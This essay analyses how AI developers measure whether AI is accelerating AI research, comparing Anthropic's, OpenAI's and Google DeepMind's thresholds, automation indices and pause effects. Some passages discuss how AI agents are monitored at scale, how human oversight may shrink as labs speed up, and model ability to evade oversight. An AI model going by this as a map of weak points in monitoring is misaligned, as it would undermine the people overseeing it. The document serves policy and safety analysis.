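Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up in the period leading to Mythos Preview but concluded that AI hadn't caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information.

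Interviews of this kind are good for finding out who had an idea, but worse for finding out when people would have had it without AI. If AI writes a researcher's code and gives her two more days a week to think, she may have her best idea months earlier, and she would still truthfully call it her own.

Anthropic also followed up several claims, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time, the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These cases are evidence of how easily people overestimate AI. But Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only claims in the model's favour, so it wouldn't have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

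It also argued that the trend only reflects the past. The rise up to Mythos Preview includes whatever help earlier models gave in building it, but nobody could yet observe how Mythos Preview would affect the development of its successors. That is true, but it applies to every new model. A company that relied on this argument would always clear its newest model and would find out about an acceleration one generation late.

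In the same document, Anthropic reasoned that if it detected no overall acceleration, it could be reasonably sure that AI wasn't accelerating progress either. The laboratory with the chip shortage shows why this didn't work under the April wording. Its overall trend is flat, yet its pace is double what it would have been without AI. Under the July wording, a company can't meet the threshold unless its overall pace has doubled, so the trend can rule that out. This is a practical advantage of the change, whichever definition tracks the danger better.

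### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

The later models Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were back on the old trend, which suggested a single jump. Then in July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3). It was the first Opus-class model above the old trend, but its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic therefore saw no sign of further acceleration beyond what it had already observed, though it called the picture inconclusive.

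Anthropic also looked at internal measures, which combine productivity estimates with data on how much its staff use AI and how much of their output AI assists. According to the company, these showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement, but not a "sustained" doubling of overall progress due to AI. It also reported no break in the trend when Opus 5 arrived. If the model had been much more helpful than Mythos 5, the company would have expected its staff to adopt it faster.

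For competitive reasons, Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. METR, which saw more of the company's evidence than the public did, thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

Part of that disagreement may be about the standard of proof. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling. In July, the company said it based its decision on not having observed a sustained doubling attributable to AI, which is harder to establish. When the evidence is thin, a company applying the first standard should lean towards declaring the threshold met, while one applying the second can keep waiting for better data.

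## AI working alone, AI working with people, and partial automation

A developer can estimate how much a model could speed up research by giving it research tasks to do alone, or by comparing what people achieve with and without it. People disagree about which result should count towards a threshold.

Tests of a model on its own are easier to repeat than tests of people working with it. Testers can give every new model the same tasks and compare the scores without accounting for differences in users' skill. These tests also show how close AI is to doing research without the people who oversee it by taking part.

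The main objection to testing AI without people is that hardly anyone does AI research by leaving a model to work alone. METR found that most of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI assistance, although its report, as thezvi quotes it, also mentions "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. For now, an acceleration would appear first in the results of people who work with AI, so such a test could miss it.

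### How each kind of test misleads

Suppose a research task has ten steps and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. Working alone, it finishes the whole task correctly with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

OpenAI estimated this same success rate in October for its agents on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose a researcher checks every step and corrects the agent when it goes wrong, which happens once per task on average. If each check takes five minutes and each correction ten, the researcher spends an hour on a task that would take six hours by hand. The researcher can then complete six times as many tasks, but a tester who looked only at unaided runs would see only that the agent fails two times in three.

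The example depends on the researcher spotting an error within five minutes. That is realistic when a program crashes, but much less realistic when an experiment runs smoothly and tests the wrong thing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mostly through poor judgement. A supervisor might have corrected them with a few remarks, but the study didn't include one.

A model can also do well alone and add little to a skilled team. Whoever writes a benchmark has already chosen the problem, stated the goal and worked out how to score the answer, and in a laboratory this can be most of the work. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Mythos Preview in April 2026.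 A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. But Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that a team of experts has already tuned for months leaves much less.

A weakness of testing AI with a team is that the results depend on the team. A model may look useless because its users haven't learned what to delegate, or very capable because they are good at fixing its mistakes. The team's results also don't show how close the model is to working alone. Two models might both double a team's output, but if one needs correcting every ten minutes and the other once a week, the second is much closer to working without people checking it.

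### The limit on partial automation

When AI does some research tasks and people still do the others, a simple formula limits how much time the people can save. Suppose a project takes people *T* hours without AI, and AI takes over a share *f* of those hours at no cost in human time. The people still need (1 − *f*)*T* hours for the rest, so

speedup = *T* / ((1 − *f*)*T*) = 1 / (1 − *f*)

The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. Automating work that takes up 26% of the time gives a speedup of 1.35×, 80% gives 5×, and 95% gives 20×.

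The formula assumes, first of all, that the automated work takes no human time, although in practice people have to explain the task, read the result and repair mistakes. If they spend a fraction *c* of the old time on this, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *cf*)

The table compares no checking with checking that takes a fifth of the old time (*c* = 0.2). The formula gives the speedup in research labour, so the table also converts this into overall progress at the example laboratory, where compute grows as before and the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour.

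| Share of time automated | Labour, no checking | Overall progress | Labour, with checking | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35× | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 80% | 5× | 1.6× | 2.8× | 1.3× |
| 89% | 9× | 2× | 3.5× | 1.4× |
| 95% | 20× | 2.7× | 4.2× | 1.5× |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 5× | 1.6× |

Without checking, the example laboratory doubles its overall pace while people still do a ninth of the work. A team can therefore reach Anthropic's pace criterion well before AI can replace it. If people have to check the AI's work, the laboratory can't double its pace even if AI does everything else, because checking would have to take only a ninth of the time the work used to take. I think the formula's most worrying implication is that a laboratory that wants to go faster eventually has to check less or let AI do the checking, so human oversight could shrink without any model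 passing a test of full autonomy.

The formula also assumes the remaining work takes as long as before. It may take longer, for example because reviewers have more code to read or no longer know the codebase well. And it assumes researchers keep the same mix of work. If they can replace an hour of careful thought with a hundred experiments that take little effort, they may gain more than the formula allows.

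### Why a share of code or tasks isn't a share of time

In the formula, *f* is a share of the hours people would have needed without AI. Laboratories rarely publish that share. They publish shares of code or tasks, which are easier to count but can differ greatly from the share of hours.

If an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and AI takes over 80% of the coding, then *f* is 24% and the speedup is 1.3×, rather than the 5× she would get if *f* were 80%. Even if AI wrote all her code, the speedup would be only 1.4×. The share of tasks automated also overstates the speedup, because AI tends to take the short tasks first. Suppose a researcher has eight tasks of half an hour each and two of eight hours each. If AI does the eight short ones, it automates 80% of the tasks but only 4 of the 20 hours, and the speedup is 1.25×.

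The amount of work can change too. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But the typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers almost certainly write less code by hand than they did then, since the code not attributed to Claude includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that Anthropic's method misses. But the two figures alone don't rule out that engineers write more by hand, because a fifth of eight is 1.6. Claude's share of the code therefore doesn't show how much time anyone saved.

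The 80% figure is for lines merged into production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code. The company calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate researchers' uplift from the eightfold rise in code, though some of his colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions. One argument in the discussion of his analysis is that if people used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code comes with less thought or discussion per line. One participant suggests that people can now try out more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

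Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting this as four years of saved labour would exaggerate the speedup, because Anthropic wouldn't have assigned anyone to spend four years on it. The fixes were still worth something, but how much depends on how far those errors had slowed other people down.

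### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It builds on work by Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the main levels as follows:

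| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The task, fully autonomously |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, where AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

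Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Such records show who did what, but not how long it took. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they might take a confident summary by another copy of themselves at face value or miss how much a researcher had contributed in an unrecorded conversation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rating error that stayed constant from month to month would distort the trend less than the level. The rise from less than 1% to 26% is also so steep that I doubt rating errors explain most of it, unless Anthropic changed the raters.

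The headline figure leaves out the work on which AI collaborates, which may save more time than the work it leads. Suppose the index did measure time, and that people need a tenth of the old time for work that AI leads and half the old time for work on which it collaborates. With 64% of the work at AL3 and 10% below that,

time left = 0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.446

and people get through 2.2 times as much. Out of every 100 hours they save about 55, and 32 of those come from collaboration.

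METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic also suggests that collaboration matters. Infobae reports that METR found the pace had nearly doubled and attributed about 80% of that to AI, though with much uncertainty. If only AI-led work saved time, labour would speed up by at most 1.35× and the example laboratory would progress only about 8% faster. Even 2.2 times the labour would make the example laboratory only 1.25 times as fast, slightly below the bottom of METR's range. So either AI saves more time than in this example, or Anthropic turns labour into progress more efficiently than the square-root rule allows.

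Staff estimates are much higher than 2.2×. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. By the formula, a 12-fold speedup leaves people with about 8% of their old work. If close to 10% of research still got little help from AI, as the index suggested for August, that part alone would take more time than a 12-fold speedup allows. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee doesn't make a company faster by the same factor.

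The index at least tracks how close AI is to working without people, but human oversight can be limited even when no work is at AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened each action before the agent carried it out, and a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reached a human reviewer each week. The researchers who assigned the tasks presumably also read much of the output, but they may not have looked at how the agents produced it.

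### OpenAI's agent-workdays

Early in September, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", which it had set as a goal for that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to do an intern's whole job or choose its own tasks, and OpenAI doesn't specify a minimum success rate. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

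OpenAI calculated its August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by adding up its agents' running time and dividing it into eight-hour days. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that the figure may sound like three additional researchers. An agent that runs around the clock supplies three agent-workdays a day, so OpenAI would get roughly the same figure if each researcher kept one agent running day and night. An hour on a dead end counts as much as an hour on a discovery, and if a new model did the same work twice as fast, the figure would fall by half.

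The figure is more useful as evidence of how quickly habits have changed. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. A person who directs several agents at once can't watch each one closely, so running time gives some indication of oversight, though it is a poor measure of output.

How often people intervene is more informative. Over about six months to July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A test without people would have counted many of these as failures. Suppose agents complete 60% of such tasks with occasional help, and half of those successes depend on the help. The agents would complete 30% alone, and people's help would account for the other 30 percentage points.

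But an intervention can be anything from a one-word answer to an hour of rewriting, so the count doesn't show how much human time the tasks took. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and it excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers had also chosen which tasks to hand over. As agents improve, people probably give them harder work, which lowers the measured success rate even while the agents become more useful.

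Some benefits appear only at the level of the team. Several groups at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one group stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. A test of individual tasks would measure the time the agent saved the researcher but not the time it saved the people who used to help.

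The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly, so AI wasn't necessarily the cause. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced, but agents could still have a large influence on research, because a one-sentence decision about what to study can determine months of work.

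### What models can do alone

Models are improving rapidly on research benchmarks whose tasks have a clear goal. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. In 2024, models succeeded about 20% of the time, and 15 months later they had saturated the test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer benchmark covering scientific research more broadly, Anthropic reports 52.6% for its September model Fable 5.1, against 24.7% for Fable 5. R&D World gives the standard error as 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the 28-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

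Anthropic has also tested agents on the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97%, using about $18,000 of compute.

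This is the most impressive of the autonomous results, but the agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as much as the two researchers. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The comparison didn't include researchers working with the agents, so it can't show whether human direction would have helped the agents or slowed them down.

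Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to testing judgement. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models to propose the next step. A separate model that could see how the session ended judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposals 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But on another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

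So a model that replaced the researcher would improve some decisions and worsen others. A researcher who knew when to take the model's advice could do better than either alone. But nobody knows during a session which decisions the model would improve, and the experiment didn't test whether researchers can tell good advice from bad.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what agents do alone in real workplaces. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks of two to four hours. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate AI's abilities in real research, and increasingly so. It gives as the reason that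 benchmark tasks must be ones that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of real work. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), also finds existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

Part of the gap comes from how people use agents. Ftrain quotes Anthropic's point that METR's test involves no human interaction, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. In Anthropic's data, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Claude might still have been able to handle longer tasks, since a person may interrupt because they have seen enough or changed their mind.

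I think Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long agents can work unsupervised in a laboratory. But AI may still be accelerating research considerably, because an agent that fails half its tasks can save a great deal of time if people can quickly tell which tasks failed.

### What a proper team test would need

Nobody seems to have published a randomised comparison of AI research teams with and without current agents. METR's trials randomised individual developers' tasks, not teams. The studies of GitHub and of a software firm weren't randomised, and neither measured research.

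A better test would randomly assign whole teams, since colleagues share code and results. Some teams would work with AI, others would work without it, and AI agents working alone would attempt the same questions. The agent-only group would cost little to add and would show how much the people contribute. All groups would need the same total budget for chips, including the chips that run the agents, because otherwise the teams with AI might do better only because they had more compute.

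The teams would need months, with time to practise beforehand, and both open-ended problems and problems with a fixed score. Graders shouldn't know who produced which result. For work on algorithms, an outside group could try each team's best method in a larger training run and measure how much compute it saves. Teams would then get credit for improvements that hold up at scale, regardless of how much code they involved. Someone would also have to record how long people spent on each intervention, so that the test measured the loss of oversight as well as the gain in speed.

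Such a test would have to be large because research results vary so much. Suppose a typical team's output differs from the average by a factor of two. For an 80% chance of detecting a true speedup of *s* at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

teams per group = 15.7 × (ln 2 / ln *s*)²

Detecting a doubling of research speed takes 16 teams with AI and 16 without. Detecting a 1.5× speedup takes 46 of each, or 368 researchers in teams of four, and detecting a 1.2× speedup takes 227 of each. Few companies could spare so many people for months, especially if half of them had to give up their AI tools.

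OpenAI's survey is a crude substitute. In it, the median researcher would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months with the agents. If that is the most they would give up, they expect 60% of the team with agents to do about as well as the whole team without them, which implies that each person does 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as much. That is far below the 12× in Anthropic's polls. The companies and questions differ, and people may dislike giving up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, but a question about such a sacrifice probably makes them think harder than a poll on Slack. In a separate question about trading compute, the median answer was 30% of the team's total.

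A company could also randomise the order in which teams get each new model. Some teams would use the previous model for a few more weeks, but nobody would have to work without AI, so far fewer people should refuse to take part. Each comparison would measure only the improvement from one model to the next, but the company could multiply the results. If five models in a row each raised output by a factor of 1.2, teams would end up about 2.5 times as productive as they were before the first one. However, errors in the comparisons would also compound, and a few weeks may be too short for a research project to show results. The company may also be unwilling to let some of its teams fall slightly behind while its competitors release new models every few months.

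## What a model could do, or what it has done

Even a perfect test of research teams would show only how much a model had helped the people who used it. The same model might help them far more after another six months of practice or with more chips. A developer therefore has to decide whether its threshold should count potential acceleration, which is the speedup a model would give if the developer used it fully, or realised acceleration, which is the speedup it has given so far. Realised acceleration is zero for a model that nobody has used yet.

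Google's acceleration level 1 applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has thereby sped up AI progress substantially. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, and OpenAI uses both a leading and a lagging indicator.

### How Google dropped "could"

In 2024, Google DeepMind set the threshold at a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory "if deployed widely", or speed up other groups' research by a similar amount. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added that a model could also meet the threshold by having already accelerated research. Later that year, Google removed potential acceleration from the definition, and did not restore it in 2026.

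| Version | Verb | Example of a large enough speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Could" | 3× algorithmic progress | None stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Can or has been used" | 2× AI progress | 2020–2024 rates |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "Has been used" | None | "Historical rates" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Has been used" | None | "Historical rates" |

The change from 3× to 2× did not lower the threshold at the example laboratory. The 3× figure counted only algorithmic progress, while the 2× figure counted AI progress as a whole. Algorithms supply half the progress at that laboratory, so tripling algorithmic progress doubles the total. The substantive changes came in version 3.0, which dropped the word "can", the multiple and the dates.

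Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance, but that doesn't explain why a model becomes a critical threat only after someone has used it. More likely, Google had changed its mind about where the danger lay. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 listed AI research under misuse, where the concern is what somebody else could do with the model. Version 3.0 gave AI research its own category and added dangers that arise inside the company, such as a stronger incentive to deploy models widely. What a model has already done at Google is natural evidence about those internal dangers.

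However, Google kept the same recommended level of protection against theft, and it still justifies that level by what a "threat actor" could do with unrestricted access to the model. That depends on what the model can do, regardless of what Google has done with it so far, so the trigger and the safeguard are no longer based on the same thing.

Version 3.1 has a similar problem with internal use. Google requires approval before any high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached one of its research levels, and it gives automating AI research as an example of such a deployment. But a model can reach acceleration level 1 only by having already sped up research, so on a literal reading the approval comes after the use it is supposed to authorise.

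Google's other provisions partly address this. Its alert thresholds can draw on expert assessments as well as test results, so it can prepare before a model reaches the level. It also requires the same approval for models that reach a lower level, which covers the ability to notice and evade basic oversight. Its automation level still applies to a model that "can" do a research team's work. These provisions don't cover a model that could double the pace of research with people's help but hasn't yet been used to do so, and that shows no unusual ability to evade oversight.

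Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, noted in late September that version 3.1 was still the newest. Google DeepMind's list of versions also ends at 3.1, and no successor seems to have appeared by the start of December.

### Has Gemini met the level?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed Google's flagship model in October 2026 and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which quotes the thresholds, Google couldn't rule out that the model was approaching those for cyberattacks, biological information and the evasion of oversight. Neither of the research levels was among them.

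The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) presents some of the evidence. Google surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of pull requests entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute.

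The two rates differ by a factor of 1.3. Over six months, the faster one adds only 0.16 points more than the slower one, less than the index used to gain in two months, which helps explain why Google couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. A real acceleration of that size would look the same at first. This is a general weakness of realised evidence, because a company can be sure of an acceleration only after it has run for a while.

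Google's leaders have described the same period differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was already helping to create its next version. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was partly responsible for the four Gemini 4 models' improvement and faster release. He also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) dates the interview to 29 November and the four releases to between 13 October and 18 November.

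So Gemini has clearly "been used to accelerate AI development", but it is less clear whether this has sped up progress substantially. Releasing four variants of one model in five weeks is fast, but it doesn't show how fast capabilities are improving. The safety report covered only one of the four, and an executive selling a product has reasons to make its development sound impressive. Still, in October Google attributed Argon's lead to money and chips, and in November its head of AI partly credited self-improvement. Version 2.0 would have given outsiders a figure to compare these statements with. Under the present wording, they can't tell whether the November statement implies that Gemini has met the level.

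frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The objection has more force for realised acceleration than for potential. An outside evaluator with access to a model can at least give it research tasks, but the staff surveys and internal indices that show what it has done for Google exist only inside Google.

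### Two laboratories with the same model

Suppose two copies of the example laboratory have the same new model. If fully used, the model would triple the pace of algorithmic progress and so double the overall pace, from two units a year to four. One laboratory gives the model to every researcher, while the other runs its safety tests and then lets no one use it.

| Wording | Laboratory that uses the model | Laboratory that locks it away |
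|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | Met | Met |
| Google, 3.0 and 3.1 | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic, if its other conditions hold | Met | Met only if it expects to use the model |

Google's present wording gives the right answer for both laboratories if the danger is speed. The laboratory that locked its model away will produce its next one no sooner than usual, so regulators and safety researchers have as much time as before. But the wording is wrong if the danger is theft, because the two sets of weights are identical and only the laboratory using the model would have had to strengthen its security. A thief would target whichever laboratory had weaker security.

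The laboratory can also change its mind and unlock the model with a single decision, while building safeguards may take months. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build, and the laboratory needs six months of results to confirm that its pace of research has doubled. If it uses the model and waits for that confirmation before it starts building, the safeguards are ready after 15 months, in which time it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If it uses the model straight away but starts building on the day its tests show what the model can do, it makes 18 months' worth before the safeguards are ready. If it starts building that day and keeps the model locked up until the safeguards are ready, it makes only nine months' worth.

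This is the best argument for basing the threshold on potential acceleration. The drawback is that the careful laboratory forgoes nine months of faster progress. If its tests overestimated the model, it gave up less progress but also gained less safety. This drawback matters less if the threshold requires better security, which the laboratory will probably need for a later model anyway, than if it requires a halt in development, because the lost time can't be recovered. It would make sense to base protection against theft on what a model could do, and limits on speed on how fast the laboratory is progressing or expects to progress.

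### Does anyone use a model harder than its owner?

Google counts its own progress as evidence because it reasons that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This premise would support Google's present wording if it were true, though Google doesn't offer it as a reason to ignore a model's potential. If nobody could get more out of a model than its owner does, the owner's results would show roughly the most that the model could do for anyone.

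Effort and results can differ, though. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled by October, while Google's index showed a rise of about 1.3× at most. The companies use different models, indices and baselines, so the gap may mean little. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that some Google employees believed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI were improving faster than Gemini, while others thought Google had caught up. But if Anthropic has simply learned to use AI better, a rival with the same skill could get more out of Gemini than Google does. Version 1.0 allowed for this possibility in its clause about other research groups, but Google has since dropped that clause.

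A thief can also skip precautions. At Google, a person checks all agent-written code before it is released. In the earlier example, in which AI took over 80% of the research work, human checking limited the laboratory's overall speedup to 1.3×. A thief with a similar laboratory who skipped these checks would get a 1.6× speedup. Skipping them might make the research worse, but somebody who steals a frontier model probably accepts more risk than its owner.

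Most thieves have far fewer chips than Google and couldn't run research at anything near its scale. The premise is therefore strong for a criminal gang, but much weaker for a state or a rival laboratory, the thieves most likely to want a model for AI research.

Inferring what a model could do from what it has done also assumes that its owner is trying to get the most out of it. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the process accelerates when a team asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. If teams need a quota, they presumably can't have as much of the model as they would like, and Google's results then understate what Argon could do for a company that gave its researchers more.

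### Is the acceleration in the weights?

Google also assumes that acceleration will come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", which is why it recommends only level 3 security. This assumption is another reason to prefer evidence of what a model has done, because testing a model outside a workflow cannot show the workflow's effect.

There is decent evidence that companies take time to reorganize around a model. Most of Anthropic's testers would rather have given up Claude Opus 4.5 than the tool they ran it in. At Google, agents were still completing fewer than one in eight pull requests on their own after AI was writing most of the code.

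A rival laboratory that stole a model could put it into its existing workflows. Other thieves can buy coding agents and adapt them, perhaps with the stolen model's help. The better models become at working alone, the less of the original workflow a thief needs. Google recognises this in recommending stronger security for a model that can automate a team's work, but the need for the original workflow is likely to decline gradually.

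If much of the acceleration comes from the workflow, a company can speed up its research without training anything, which counts against waiting for results. A model that made little difference in April may make a large difference by October if its users have built better tools and learned what to delegate. Google reassesses later versions of a model when they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, so a better workflow around the same model might not prompt a new assessment. A threshold based on past results would leave the model in the lower category until somebody noticed that research had sped up.

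### What it would take to test potential

To estimate potential acceleration, a developer has to specify what it means to use a model fully. The phrase "if deployed widely" doesn't specify how many chips the researchers have, which tools they use or how long they get to adapt. Greenblatt sets some of these conditions in his labour levels, where he allows a company about six months to fit the AI into its work and lets it spend as much on running the AI as on salaries. A developer could adopt similar conditions and publish them with its estimate.

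The estimate would still be a forecast, and such forecasts have been poor. Benchmark results have suggested that agents can work alone for much longer than they manage in real laboratories, and Anthropic's staff disagreed widely about what its models could do with three more months' work on their tools. Ruling potential out is easier, and Davidson's set of ten research tasks is meant to do this. A developer that can't rule it out with that test could start work on security while it gathers evidence about speed.

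How often the developer tests also matters. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The example laboratory's effective compute grows sixfold in about ten months at its ordinary pace and in about five at double that pace, so tests triggered by compute growth become more frequent as research speeds up. Google now requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It can run its early-warning tests more often if progress is fast, but a model kept for its own researchers could speed up research before the release assessment is due.

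### When a laboratory slows itself down

OpenAI and Anthropic between them paused some training and some use of tools by their models in 2026. While it lasts, such a pause slows progress without reducing how much a model could accelerate research. The weights don't change, so a thief could do as much with the model at the end of the pause as at the start.

A laboratory that stops all research for *w* weeks out of *N*, and otherwise works at *m* times its old pace, has an average pace of

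measured pace = *m* × (1 − *w*/*N*)

The table shows what happens to a laboratory that was working exactly twice as fast as before. The two-week figure is the wait Anthropic announced on 30 November, and the six-week figure is the shortest delay it announced to the training of its next model.

| Pause | Measured over 3 months | Over 6 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.7× | 1.8× | 1.9× |
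| 6 weeks | 1.1× | 1.5× | 1.8× |

In every case, a laboratory that had met a 2× threshold no longer appears to meet it. The effect of the actual measures should be smaller, because neither stops all research. Improvements can also accumulate while training is delayed, so that the next model comes later but is better than it would have been. The measured pace would then fall and recover, even though the laboratory's ability to do research had not changed.

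The dip in measured pace during a pause is acceptable, because people really do have more time then, and giving them time is one purpose of the threshold. But it would be a mistake to remove safeguards because the pace had fallen, since the laboratory could then return to its old speed without them. Google's wording partly prevents this, because a model that "has been used" to accelerate research still meets the threshold however slowly the company moves afterwards. However, if the company finishes a stronger model and holds it back during the pause, that model doesn't meet the threshold because it hasn't been used to accelerate research.

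Anthropic's word "expects" covers the stronger model if the company plans to use it, but the word creates a different problem when the slowdown is meant to last. If the example laboratory stopped its research during each of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei has proposed as law, it would take eight or nine months over each generation instead of six, and its pace would fall from twice the old level to between 1.3 and 1.5 times. A company that intended to obey the limit could then say that it no longer expected a doubling, and the threshold that justified the limit would no longer apply. Anthropic could avoid this by applying the threshold to the pace it would expect if it lifted its own restraints.

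In November, Anthropic at least acted in a sensible order. It declared its threshold met based on what it expected from future models, and it announced the wait and the delay 20 days later. If it had counted only realised acceleration, it could have put off the declaration until those models had produced results, and delaying training would have pushed those results back further. Training won't start before January, so the next estimates of Anthropic's pace may well be lower than METR's in October. That would be good evidence that the company had slowed down, but no evidence that its models had become less able to speed up research.

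## Where to draw a line when automation grows gradually

A developer has to choose a threshold level whether it counts what a model could do or what the model has done. Because AI takes over research one task at a time, any level will separate two nearly identical models. Suppose AI does 88% of the work at the example laboratory and nobody has to check it. By the formulas used earlier, the laboratory progresses 1.94 times as fast as it would without AI. With a slightly better model that does 89%, it progresses 2.01 times as fast. A threshold at 2× puts these two models on opposite sides, although the researchers who use them would hardly notice a difference.

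The curve has no corner below 100%, so its shape gives no reason to draw the line at any particular point. It only gets steadily steeper, with the step from 95% to 96% adding about four times as much speed as the step from 88% to 89%.

### Useful lines and real ones

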